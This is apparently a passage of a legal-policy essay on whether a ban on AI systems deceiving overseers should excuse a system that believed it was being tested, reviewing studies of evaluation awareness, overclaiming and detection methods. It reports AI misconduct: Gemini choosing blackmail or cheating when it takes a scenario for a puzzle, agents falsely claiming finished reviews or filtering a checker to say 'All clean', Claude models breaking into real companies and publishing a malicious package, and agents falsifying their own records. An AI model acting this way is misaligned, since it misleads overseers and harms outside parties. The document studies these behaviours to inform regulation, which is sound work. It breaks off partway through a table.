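Models sometimes take real requests for fiction, though the clearest examples are anecdotes. In early 2026, a user of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro posted extracts from its displayed reasoning about events more recent than its training data. When asked about a broadcast from the White House, the model concluded that its search results were almost certainly simulated and that it was being tested on how it handled invented scenarios. On another question, it suspected that news from 2026 was satire or came from an alternate reality. The user said it nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, and another user reported seeing similar reasoning. The first user chose the examples, and nobody counted how often this happens.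 Still, the examples involve the mistake on which a belief defence depends, because a real person was asking a real question.

None of these studies measures how often a system makes a false statement to a real overseer because it believes it is being tested. The share of audits in which a system says it believes this could be close to ChatGPT's hundredths of a percent or to the institute's 36%, so a belief defence could be rare or routine.

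### What Gemini did when it suspected a test

How much a defence would excuse also depends on what a system does once it suspects it is being tested. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that whether Gemini then behaves better depends on what kind of test it suspects, though many researchers assume that a system will behave better because good behaviour passes the test.

They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro through three sets of scenarios. The first consisted of 40 simulated workplaces in which the task conflicted with ethics. In one, the agent had to complete patient records before an audit, although some of the data did not exist. The second was a guessing game in which the model could cheat by opening the file that held the secret number. The third came from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the organisations that use them. The model reads company emails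 and learns that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The emails make clear that blackmail is the only way to stop him.

A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded whether Gemini clearly treated the scenario as artificial and, if so, what Gemini took it to be. When Gemini suspected a trap, such as bait or an attempt to make it break its safety rules, it avoided misconduct. When it suspected a test of its ethics or safety, it misbehaved less than usual. It misbehaved more when it thought it was facing a puzzle, a test of its abilities, or a simulation or role play without real consequences. Misconduct was only slightly less common in the runs where Gemini clearly treated the scenario as artificial than in all runs together.

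The extracts from Gemini's reasoning show how believing a situation is a puzzle can lead to misconduct. In the blackmail scenario, Gemini sometimes treated the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive as clues pointing to blackmail as the solution. Some runs mixed several beliefs. In one, the model recognised a classic ethics test, wondered whether there was a trap, and then manipulated the data anyway, remarking on how clever the puzzle was.

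The researchers say they have no direct evidence that the beliefs caused the conduct. They had few examples of suspected traps and simulations, and they disagreed about whether one passage showed role play. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to behave unethically in the same scenarios, so the pattern may not extend to every developer's models. The researchers did see similar behaviour in Kimi K2.5. The instructions for judging misconduct also excused an agent that sincerely acted on a plausible reading of its task, so the results may already leave out some of the conduct that a belief defence would cover.

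Claude models seem to fit the usual assumption better. Google DeepMind's researchers cite a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, which says that Claude Opus misbehaved less when it voiced evaluation awareness. When testers altered the model's internal activity so that it voiced less awareness, it misbehaved more. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. If a model like this lied to an auditor, it would be less likely than Gemini to have done so because it believed the audit was a test.

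### Whether the belief causes the conduct

An excuse based on belief makes sense only if the belief helps explain the conduct. Suspecting a test does not excuse a system that would have lied to the auditor anyway. Researchers can investigate whether the suspicion affects what a model does by inserting it into the model's stated reasoning, or deleting it, and letting the model continue from there.

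Their results conflict. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that such edits changed how often models took covert actions. Baek and colleagues add that removing the awareness reliably increased misbehaviour. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of eight open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. They also compared unedited runs in which models voiced suspicion with runs in which they didn't, and again found little difference. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Aranguri and Bloom found voiced awareness was associated with safer behaviour across models and caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark.

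The findings probably conflict partly because the teams measured different things. A model's suspicion that it is being tested may affect whether it acts covertly during a long task without changing its answer on a benchmark. Results also depend on the model. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted test awareness inside several models and found effects that varied in size and even in direction. None of these teams measured whether a model lies to an auditor, so their results can't settle whether a belief that it was being tested would explain such a lie.

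*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, used a simpler method. Each prompt began with a sentence stating that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. Almost all the models then mentioned tests more often and gave less biased answers. Gemini, too, misbehaved less when it suspected a test of its behaviour. A sentence announcing a game might have had the opposite effect.

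A model can also respond to a test without mentioning it. Researchers have trained a model to add type hints, a kind of label in computer code, whenever it treats an exchange as an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses cases where the model adds the hints but voices no suspicion. According to the abstract on open-weight models, monitoring only a model's output will systematically miss this kind of awareness. Counts based on voiced belief could therefore be too low as well as too high.

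### Which beliefs a drafter would want to excuse

A system that "believed it was in a test" may have held any of several beliefs, which can have opposite effects on conduct, and not all of them should excuse deception. A system that lies while believing its honesty is being tested has as weak an excuse as one that fails a capability evaluation on purpose. Most of the evidence suggests that systems usually behave better when they believe their honesty is being tested. If so, such lies should be uncommon, and refusing to excuse them will affect few systems.

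A system that believes it is solving a puzzle has a better claim to a defence, since players may look for unconventional solutions in a game. But somebody usually relies on the score. In one version of the guessing game, the model was told to solve the problem in the intended spirit and not to cheat. If it reads the number from the file and presents it as the result of a search, it misleads whoever wanted to measure its reasoning, even if it correctly believes the situation is a puzzle.

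Another possibility, which Baek and colleagues call performative misalignment, is that a model misbehaves because it has recognised a researcher and is producing the result it expects the researcher to find interesting. In support of this, they trained four models to be more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they want to hear, and the models became better at picking up cues that they were being evaluated. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four. They do not claim to have ruled out deliberate scheming. But a model that performs for an examiner must believe that there is an examiner, so it can't be excused on the ground that it thought nobody would use its answer.

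The case for an excuse is strongest when the system believes the exchange is fiction, or a simulation in which nobody needs a true answer. Google DeepMind's researchers make a similar point about Gemini, whose conduct would be easier to justify if its scenarios really were games or stories. But Gemini also misbehaved more when it held this belief. The researchers warn that a model that readily slips into solving puzzles may do the same in real use, and the worry seems to apply to role play too. A drafter who excuses this belief would therefore be excusing one that may make the forbidden conduct more likely.

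The systems in the anecdotes about dates need no belief defence. If a system takes current news for satire and tells a regulator that an event never happened, it believes what it is telling her, so it is mistaken about the event and is not deceiving her.

The belief-sensitive clause partly makes this distinction, because it requires a belief that no real overseer would rely on the statement. But because the clause includes the word "test", a developer's lawyer could still base an argument on any mention of a test in the system's reasoning. A drafter could leave the word out and excuse only a belief that the exchange was fiction or a simulation in which nobody, including an evaluator, needed a true answer. The agent with the shutdown check would probably not qualify, because it gave the reply it thought was expected and so seems to have assumed that somebody was judging its answer.

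## Proving a breach when belief does not matter

Under strict wording, an adjudicator in the case of the skipped shutdown check can prove each element from ordinary records, without reading the agent's stated reasoning. The auditor's copy of the exchange proves that the agent made the statement and that she received it. The regulator's letter appointing her proves that she was a real overseer. She approved the release because of the answer, so the answer was clearly important. To prove the statement was false, the adjudicator needs the log of the agent's tool calls, which records the commands it ran and the files it opened. If the agent ran the check, the log will contain a shutdown command and its result.

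### What the records can prove

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used the same comparison to test for false work reports. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release, and checked each final report against the transcript. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results. In 35.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent claimed a complete review but had left at least one file unopened. The researchers did not have to infer intent, but they needed a second AI model to judge what each report claimed.

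In another 18.7% of runs, the agent left files unopened and did not mention it. If drafters count these omissions as deception, a different system can look worst. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 100 runs, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 5. With the omissions included, Grok misled its user in 62 runs, while the figure for Opus 5 stayed at 36.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a false report that reached the company's own staff. The model edited an internal research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this, the script was found to have assigned the known answer instead of computing it. Together, the draft and the script prove that the model made a false statement. OpenAI adds that the model knew it had not done the work, but an adjudicator applying strict wording would not need to prove that. She would still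 have to decide whether the equation could affect an overseer's decision.

One way the developer can contest such a case is to argue that the statement did not mean what the overseer took it to mean. In contract cases, US courts settle such arguments by considering how a reasonable recipient would have understood the words. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, gives the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which the court held that an offer made in jest is binding if the recipient could reasonably take it seriously. Similarly, if an agent privately treats an audit as staged but nothing in its answer shows this, the auditor can reasonably take the answer at face value. The same test can protect the speaker. A teenager who sued Pepsi for a fighter jet shown in a commercial lost because no reasonable viewer would have thought the company was offering one.

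The developer can also dispute that the agent's statement was false, and falsity is often harder to prove than in the shutdown case. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 395 claims that agents had made about their work and then withdrawn or corrected when a user objected. In 56 of them, the records did not show what state the work had been in, so the researchers could not classify the error even though the agent had admitted making one.

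They also separate false claims from unsupported ones. One agent filtered a code checker's output so that it showed only that a check had run, not whether the code was clean, and then announced "All clean". A clause limited to false statements covers that announcement only if someone can show that the code had a fault, as a later check did in this case.

Ignoring the stated reasoning usually seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used public conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use, with an AI judge labelling the replies. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. However, these are errors in overall rates, and a judge can get a rate about right while misjudging many individual cases.

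### Ayres and Balkin's argument

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, make a legal case for dropping the mental element. Many rules make liability depend on the actor's intent. Current AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do, so a company might escape such a rule by giving the work to one.

Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. The law could presume that a system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intention and hold the people who build and use the system to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. In their view, replacing a human agent with an artificial one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

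Ayres and Balkin also explain why a speaker's state of mind sometimes matters in law. A US public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that protection, people might be afraid to speak about public affairs. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give an AI system the same protection, because it has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

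Ayres and Balkin's objection is weaker against the belief-sensitive clause than it seems. That clause makes belief an excuse, so the adjudicator can find a breach without proving any state of mind. If AI systems have no beliefs, none of them can qualify for the excuse, and the clause gives the same results as the strict one. The objection does work against a clause that requires proof that the system knew its overseer was real.

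The argument also supports objective standards in general more than strict liability. When a model accuses a real person of invented crimes, Ayres and Balkin would hold its designers liable if they had designed or trained it carelessly, as with a defective product. They cite a 2023 US Senate bill that would have replaced the intent requirement in securities law with strict liability, except for people who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

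Ayres and Balkin's main examples involve harm to outsiders, such as a person whom a model defames or an author whose work it copies. The company gains from the system while somebody else bears the harm, and liability makes the company pay for the risk. If a system misleads its own developer, the developer bears some of the harm, for instance when the system's code does not work as promised, so it already has its own reasons to fix the fault. An agent that deceives a company is also hardly acting on its behalf, which weakens their comparison with an employer who is liable for what employees do on the job.

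But the argument still applies when the developer's mistake endangers other people. If an agent falsely tells its developer that a shutdown check passed, the public is exposed to the unchecked model just as it would be if the agent had misled an outside auditor. With a belief defence, the developer could even plead both that the agent thought it was in a test and that staff who trusted the agent repeated the result to the regulator in good faith. The argument is much weaker when an agent falsely claims to have tidied up code that only the developer uses.

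### A deception rule without intent

US regulators have long enforced a ban on deceptive advertising without having to prove intent. Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide. Neither condition depends on what the advertiser knew or intended, and the FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled. An FTC enforcement statement (2016) repeats the test.

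Much of the FTC's approach to deceptive advertising would suit a ban on deceiving overseers. The FTC judges an advertisement by its effect on its intended audience, so it reads a drug advertisement aimed at doctors as a doctor would. It does not hold advertisers responsible for every foolish reading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. An adjudicator could likewise ask how a competent auditor would understand an agent's answer.

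The FTC also treats an objective claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it, because consumers assume that such claims have one. Overseers likewise assume that an agent has a basis for what it reports about its work. Suppose the agent had never tried the shutdown command but told the auditor that it works, and it did work. The strict clause would not apply, because the statement was true. A drafter could extend the clause to statements that imply a check the system did not make.

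The comparison is weaker on volume. An advertiser writes few enough claims for a lawyer to read them before publication, but a developer whose agents write thousands of reports a day cannot have a lawyer read them all first.

### A thousand breaches a day

The main drawback of strict wording is that it also covers honest errors. The agent that opened the wrong log file is in breach, and so is a model that hallucinates, meaning that it produces a plausible falsehood without any purpose. A drafter can excuse such errors, but then the adjudicator has to find out whether the system believed what it reported, which is a different question from whether the report was accurate. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of errors in papers written by AI agents, cites work that measures honesty and accuracy separately.

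Logs often don't show why an agent's report was inaccurate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real programming sessions for episodes in which a user objected to what an agent had done. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work, and in nearly half of these cases the researchers could not tell why from the log.

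Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's agents send 200,000 reports a day to staff who oversee its AI systems, and 0.5% of the reports contain a false statement. That makes 1,000 breaches a day. If a materiality test keeps 1% of these, 10 remain. The table replaces the 0.5% with two rates that researchers have measured and keeps the other invented numbers.

| Source of the rate | Share of reports | Breaches a day | Left by a 1% materiality test |
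|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.5% | 1,000 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 replies in ChatGPT claiming to have finished work it had not done (Williams and colleagues) | 0.26% | 518 | 5 |
| Coding agents' work reports with at least one false or unsupported claim (Yang and colleagues) | 37.24% | 74,480 | 745 |

The measured rates differ by a factor of more than 140, partly because a work report makes many checkable claims while most chat replies describe no completed work. Yang and colleagues also counted unsupported claims, which the strict clause would not cover. Most recipients of these replies and reports were ordinary users or programmers, not overseers of an AI system. But a developer's own agents do much the same work as those in the last row, so 0.5% may be optimistic.

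It is unclear whether the problem is shrinking. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. Tang and colleagues found that coding agents failed less often overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of their failures.

A regulator that receives reports of 1,000 breaches a day has to choose which to pursue. The FTC, for example, looks closely before acting over cheap goods that people buy often and can easily judge. But wide discretion attracts criticism. The International Center for Law and Economics (2017) objected to the idea of the FTC presuming materiality without considering context or contrary evidence, then relying on companies' readiness to settle to avoid court review of its interpretation. An AI developer with thousands of technical breaches would also have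 a strong reason to settle, and it might suspect that the regulator had singled it out for some other reason.

If every developer crossed the red line hundreds of times a day, a breach finding would also no longer show the public or the regulator that anything was wrong.

The effect on developers may be worse, because a company that looks harder finds more breaches. Yang and colleagues built a detector that caught 86.98% of unfaithful claims, while a model simply asked to look for them caught 59.71%. If both figures held for the 1,000 invented breaches, a developer that switched to the better detector would find about 870 a day instead of 597, even though its agents were no less honest. Reporting duties like those California and New York have adopted begin only once a developer learns of something to report, so a developer could avoid them by not looking.

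Regulators could not easily make up for this. Sheahan and Carroll note that outsiders generally cannot see how people use a developer's models. Their public data was also much less reliable for the misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, including false claims of finished work and lies about tools. Prediction errors for these kinds of misbehaviour were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

### Materiality, repetition and protected reports

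The usual reply to the volume problem is a materiality test. The strict clause already has one, but far more than 1% of false reports may still count as breaches, because a false "done" almost always affects whether the reader checks the work. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file, so the false claim often hid a real failure.

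A test based on damage would remove much more. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, 90.5% of all episodes only wasted the user's effort or reduced their trust, and 0.07% did damage that was hard to reverse. But these users noticed the problem and objected, often before it could do harm. A false shutdown result also does no visible damage until somebody sends the shutdown command.

Sorting by type of conduct has a similar weakness. OpenAI grades misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4 and regards overclaiming as mostly low in severity, but the agent's answer to the auditor was also an overclaim. Sorting by subject makes more sense, as the FTC does when it presumes that claims about health and safety are material. A drafter could list subjects that always count as important, such as shutdown, monitoring, dangerous capabilities and the results of safety tests, and require proof of importance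 for everything else.

A repetition requirement would excuse isolated slips, but a model runs in many copies at once, so almost any fault will recur somewhere. Most of the 1,000 invented breaches would probably meet that requirement. Repetition is more useful for counting breaches. If the adjudicator treats all false statements from the same fault as one breach, 1,000 statements might become a few dozen breaches, each with a fault for the developer to fix. A single false answer about a listed subject should still be enough to prove a breach, or the agent with the shutdown check would not be covered.

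Protected self-reporting deals with the developer's incentives more directly. The law could waive or reduce the penalty for a developer that finds a false statement, reports it promptly and corrects any decision that relied on it, while leaving the breach finding in place. Ayres and Balkin suggest something similar for copyright. Instead of litigating each output, they would ask whether a company had made enough effort to reduce the risk. The protection needs limits, since a developer could bury one serious lie in a file of 1,000 trivial errors. It should cover only reports that separate the listed subjects from the rest, and a developer that withheld what it knew should lose it.

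Developers would probably use automated detectors to produce these reports, and detectors make mistakes. About one in eleven alarms from Yang and colleagues' detector was false. In one case, an agent said that an installation had created a file, as such installations normally do. The detector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed it afterwards. A person should therefore review an alarm before it becomes a breach finding.

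### Where belief comes back

The speaker's state of mind can still matter when deciding whether a claim is material. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false, reasoning that the seller must have meant it to have an effect. By the same logic, a regulator could cite an agent's stated reasoning as evidence of materiality if the agent noted there that the auditor would approve the release if the agent confirmed the check.

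Used this way, belief can help prove a breach but cannot excuse one. A developer might plead that an answer was unimportant because its agent thought nobody would act on it. That plea fails as long as the clause defines importance by what could affect a reasonable overseer, because the agent's opinion of its audience is then irrelevant. A drafter who wants to keep belief out altogether can rely on the list of subjects and omit the presumption based on knowledge. She should also be careful about borrowing OpenAI's severity scale, because its top grade applies only to behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

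Falsity is harder to separate from belief when a system makes a statement about itself. If an evaluator asks a system whether it tried its best on a capability test, or how confident it is in a result, no log of tool calls can show whether the answer is false. Advertising law has the same difficulty with opinions, and the FTC's statement allows action against an opinion that is not honestly held. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, hiding the stated reasoning worsened predictions of concealed uncertainty the most, roughly tripling the error. Even under a strict clause, where it need not matter whether a system believed it was in a test, proving that it answered falsely about its own beliefs requires evidence of what it believed.

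## Proving what a system believed

Under the belief-sensitive clause, the adjudicator in the case of the skipped shutdown check has to decide what the agent believed the auditor to be when it answered her. In its stated reasoning, the agent called the audit "probably staged". This is some evidence of its belief, but a model can write this without acting on it, or act on a suspicion it never writes down. The adjudicator needs a definition of belief that she can apply to a model, and evidence that fits the definition.

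### A definition a tribunal could use

Philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude towards the truth of a proposition, but they disagree about what that attitude involves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that representationalists look for something inside the believer that stands for the proposition, while dispositionalists look at how the believer behaves. A representationalist adjudicator would have to find the thought "this auditor is fake" inside the model. A dispositionalist would ask whether the model behaved as it would towards a fake auditor.

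In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a view close to the dispositionalist one. They suggest that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. *Truthful AI* (2021) would also require the belief to correspond to the computations that cause the behaviour. That requirement makes sense for research but would be much harder to prove at a hearing.

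A tribunal could treat a test belief, meaning a system's belief that it is only being tested, as a state inferred from how the system's behaviour changes as the evidence about its situation changes. If the agent answers differently once it has proof that the auditor is real, it makes sense to say that it previously believed she was not. If it gives the same answer despite the proof, a test belief doesn't explain the answer and so can't excuse it.

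*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) turns the criminal law of intent into tests for software. Under its definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, can foresee that its action may cause it, and aims at it. An agent also counts as aiming at a result if another available action was less likely to cause it. Foresight and likelihood depend on the agent's own estimates, so a system that is certain an auditor is fictional does not intend to mislead a real one.

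The agent with the shutdown check was not certain that the check was staged. Ashton requires only that a result be foreseeable, not likely, because otherwise an assassin who takes a very long shot could deny intending to hit anyone. If "probably staged" left some chance that the auditor was real, the agent could foresee misleading her, and an honest answer would have been less likely to mislead her. Read literally, Ashton's definition makes the deception intentional. The belief-sensitive clause does not say how confident a system must be that its overseer is not real. A drafter could take a similar approach and excuse only a system that did not treat a real overseer as a serious possibility.

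In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) defend asking such questions about machines, arguing that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. For AI systems, they propose five factors: how much initiative the system took, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design led people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting was. None of the five concerns what the system believed about its situation. A regulator can use them to help attribute the agent's false answer to a company, but not to decide whether to excuse it.

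Smith and colleagues are more sceptical than their definition might suggest. People can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they know roughly what it wants. Nobody is as sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so several combinations of belief and goal can explain the same answer. The agent may have said that the check passed because it thought the auditor was fake, or because it wanted approval for the release whether or not she was real.

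Models' beliefs also shift with their prompts far more than people's do. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity so firmly that they think the prompt changed its beliefs about itself. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. For some answers, then, there may be no stable fact about the model's beliefs that could decide a case.

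Adjudicators may not share these doubts. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story in which a human, a company or a robot used a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. When the story stated that the robot knew about the pollution, participants generally accepted this as readily as they did for the human or the company. They did not switch to weaker phrases such as "had information" when offered them. Their judgements of blame depended mostly on what the agent knew.

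The one exception was when the pollution made people ill. Participants then ascribed less knowledge to the robot than to the human, and blamed it less. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. If so, after a disaster, a lay tribunal might accept too readily that a system did not understand its situation.

### Three intrusions and what the models wrote

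A developer arguing that its system believed it was being tested would probably produce the system's stated reasoning first, because the system wrote it while acting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) shows that such a record can be informative but difficult to use. A ban on deceiving overseers would not cover these incidents, because they were intrusions into computer systems. They are still relevant because the models recorded what they believed about their situation, and those beliefs were mixed and changed during the runs.

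Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In each of the six, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

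Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's web domain. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but this did not lead it to stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

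Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with the same name to publish on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried and failed to find money to pay for a phone number, then found a free email provider that worked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

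Early in this run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then argued its way back to believing it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. It never revisited this conclusion. When automated scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted actors.

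The third model, an internal research model, couldn't reach its target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. For most of the run, it treated the machines it reached as simulated. Then it noticed that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

Suppose that each model had instead been giving false answers to a real auditor. Opus 4.7 would have no belief defence for anything it said after recognising that she was real. Deciding that she was part of the exercise would not help, because a real overseer can take part in an exercise and still rely on the answers. The internal model could have a defence for its early answers, given when it believed it was being tested, and it would have stopped lying once it no longer believed this. To reach either result, the adjudicator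 must match each statement to the model's reasoning at that point. Ashton likewise insists that a court judge intent as it was at the moment of the act.

Mythos 5 would be the hardest case. Its developer's lawyers would quote its conclusion that it was in a simulation, the regulator would quote its earlier remark about a real attack, and both quotations would be accurate. A system that has a task to finish and can talk itself out of an inconvenient doubt might end up sincere, but sincerity seems a poor reason to excuse it.

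Anthropic's assessment gives some support to both positions. It judges that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour "regardless of what it believed about its environment", which is how a supporter of strict wording would judge a false statement. But it also says that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation, and it considers the models' false belief arguably reasonable. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

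Outsiders had to take most of this on trust at first, because the developer holds the system's stated reasoning. When Anthropic published its account, it was still discussing a review in which METR, an independent evaluator, would have access to all the transcripts. Anthropic promised the public one lightly redacted transcript.

Even a complete record can mislead. Smith and colleagues think that stated reasoning is a sound guide to deception in current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing down a plan. They add that stated reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour, and that future models may reason in code or without text. Even now, a model can give a short false answer without a written plan, so the adjudicator can't infer much from reasoning that never mentions a test. She also can't assume that the record is genuine. Wijk, Cotra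 and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had falsified parts of some of their own records.

### Asking the system

An investigator could ask the agent whether it thought the auditor was real. Anyone with access to the same version of the model can do this, but they need the full transcript to ask in the original context. According to Smith and colleagues, checking that a model gives consistent answers to rephrased questions is often enough to establish what it believes. But this may fail if the model is keeping up a lie, because it can also lie about what it believes.

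A direct question can also give the model the idea that it is being tested. To reduce this problem, Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the likely author of a prompt had. It very often guessed a safety researcher or machine-learning engineer for prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty, but seldom did for prompts from real applications. An investigator could similarly ask the agent who had most likely sent the auditor's message. The answer would still only show what the agent concludes when asked, and the agent may not have considered the question during the audit.

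Another approach is to tell the system that it can stop role-playing. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini this, it almost always dropped the character that a MASK prompt had given it. If the agent then admitted that it had never run the check, that would suggest it had been playing a role. However, the researchers are unsure whether dropping a role easily shows that a model did not believe in it at the time. A system that had lied deliberately might also claim that it had only been role-playing.

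### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them, such as one that distinguishes tests from real use. Researchers can build probes for open-weight models, but for most commercial models only the developer can access the activations.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, published in August 2026, compares what probes detect with what models write. The researchers built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task twice, once as a real user's request and once as part of an evaluation, and the probes used the average difference between the resulting activations. They then tested the probes on real ChatGPT conversations and MASK prompts that they had not used to build them.

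Given a random test prompt and a random real one, the probe could identify which was which more than 70% of the time at one or more layers of every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The internal states of all six models therefore differed somewhat between tests and real use.

The models rarely said they suspected a test. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the MASK prompts. The probe's ratings of how test-like the prompts were also did not reliably match where a model voiced suspicion. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the correlation for random directions in the activations.

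The internal signal can nevertheless affect what a model writes. The researchers altered the activations of four models during generation, a technique called steering. Pushing the activations towards the test-like side increased voiced awareness in three of the models, with peak increases of about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing. Pushing the other way did not consistently reduce voiced awareness, which was already close to zero.

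These results further weaken any argument from a model's silence, but a probe reading does not prove belief. A model might detect that an auditor's questions resemble a benchmark and still treat the auditor as real. In the two models whose training stages the researchers could compare, the distinction was already present before assistant training, which suggests that the probes partly detect how tests are written.

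A probe that ranks seven pairs in ten correctly is also too weak to decide a single case, especially when that figure comes from its best-performing layer. The test and real prompts also differed in topic, style and length, although the pairs used to build the probes did not. Better probes may come, but Smith and colleagues point out that validating any deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they don't have enough. Validating a detector of test belief would likewise require cases in which somebody already knew what the model believed.

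Ashton is more hopeful. He quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, and he replies that algorithms "can be peered into". People can look inside a language model, but they can't yet interpret what they find well enough to establish what it believed about a particular auditor.

### Running the exchange again

Reruns fit the working definition of belief best because they test how the system's answer changes with the evidence. The investigator runs the same exchange with the same model many times, then changes the cues about whether the auditor is real and runs it again. Smith and colleagues recommend such experiments and compare them to testing a dog that whines at the door when it wants to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned that whining works and is not acting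 on what the owner thinks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent falsely claims to have run the check in 60 of 100 reruns of the original exchange. The investigator then repeats the reruns with added proof that the auditor is real. If the false claims fell to 5 in 100, that would support the defence. If they stayed at about 60, the agent's belief about whether the auditor was real would explain little. If they rose to 90, the agent would be more honest in apparent tests than with real overseers, which is the result testers fear most.

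The proof that the auditor is real has to be chosen carefully. A letter from the regulator that mentions an inspection of the logs would provide it, but would also alert the agent that the auditor could catch it lying. If the agent then told the truth, nobody could tell whether it did so because it believed she was real or because it knew she could catch it. The agent might also treat the letter as an instruction to role-play, or disbelieve it, as the models in Baek and colleagues' study often disbelieved a similar assurance.

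Reruns also measure a tendency, while the adjudicator has to judge one answer. If an agent makes the false claim in 60 of 100 reruns, something other than the prompt affects each result. The investigator needs the original model version, tools and files, which the developer usually controls. The developer could run many variations and submit only the most favourable one, so an independent evaluator should design the reruns or repeat them. The METR review that Anthropic described would include some access to the models, which would make reruns possible.

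### How much one indicator proves

Suppose an investigator combines some of this evidence into a single indicator of test belief. In this invented example, the indicator is positive for 80% of false answers that a system gave because it believed it was in a test (the sensitivity) and for 10% of other false answers (the false-positive rate). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a false answer with a positive result came from a test belief also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all false answers that came from such beliefs.

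| Out of 1,000 false answers to real overseers | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Given in a true test belief | 50 | 500 |
| Of these, indicator positive | 40 | 400 |
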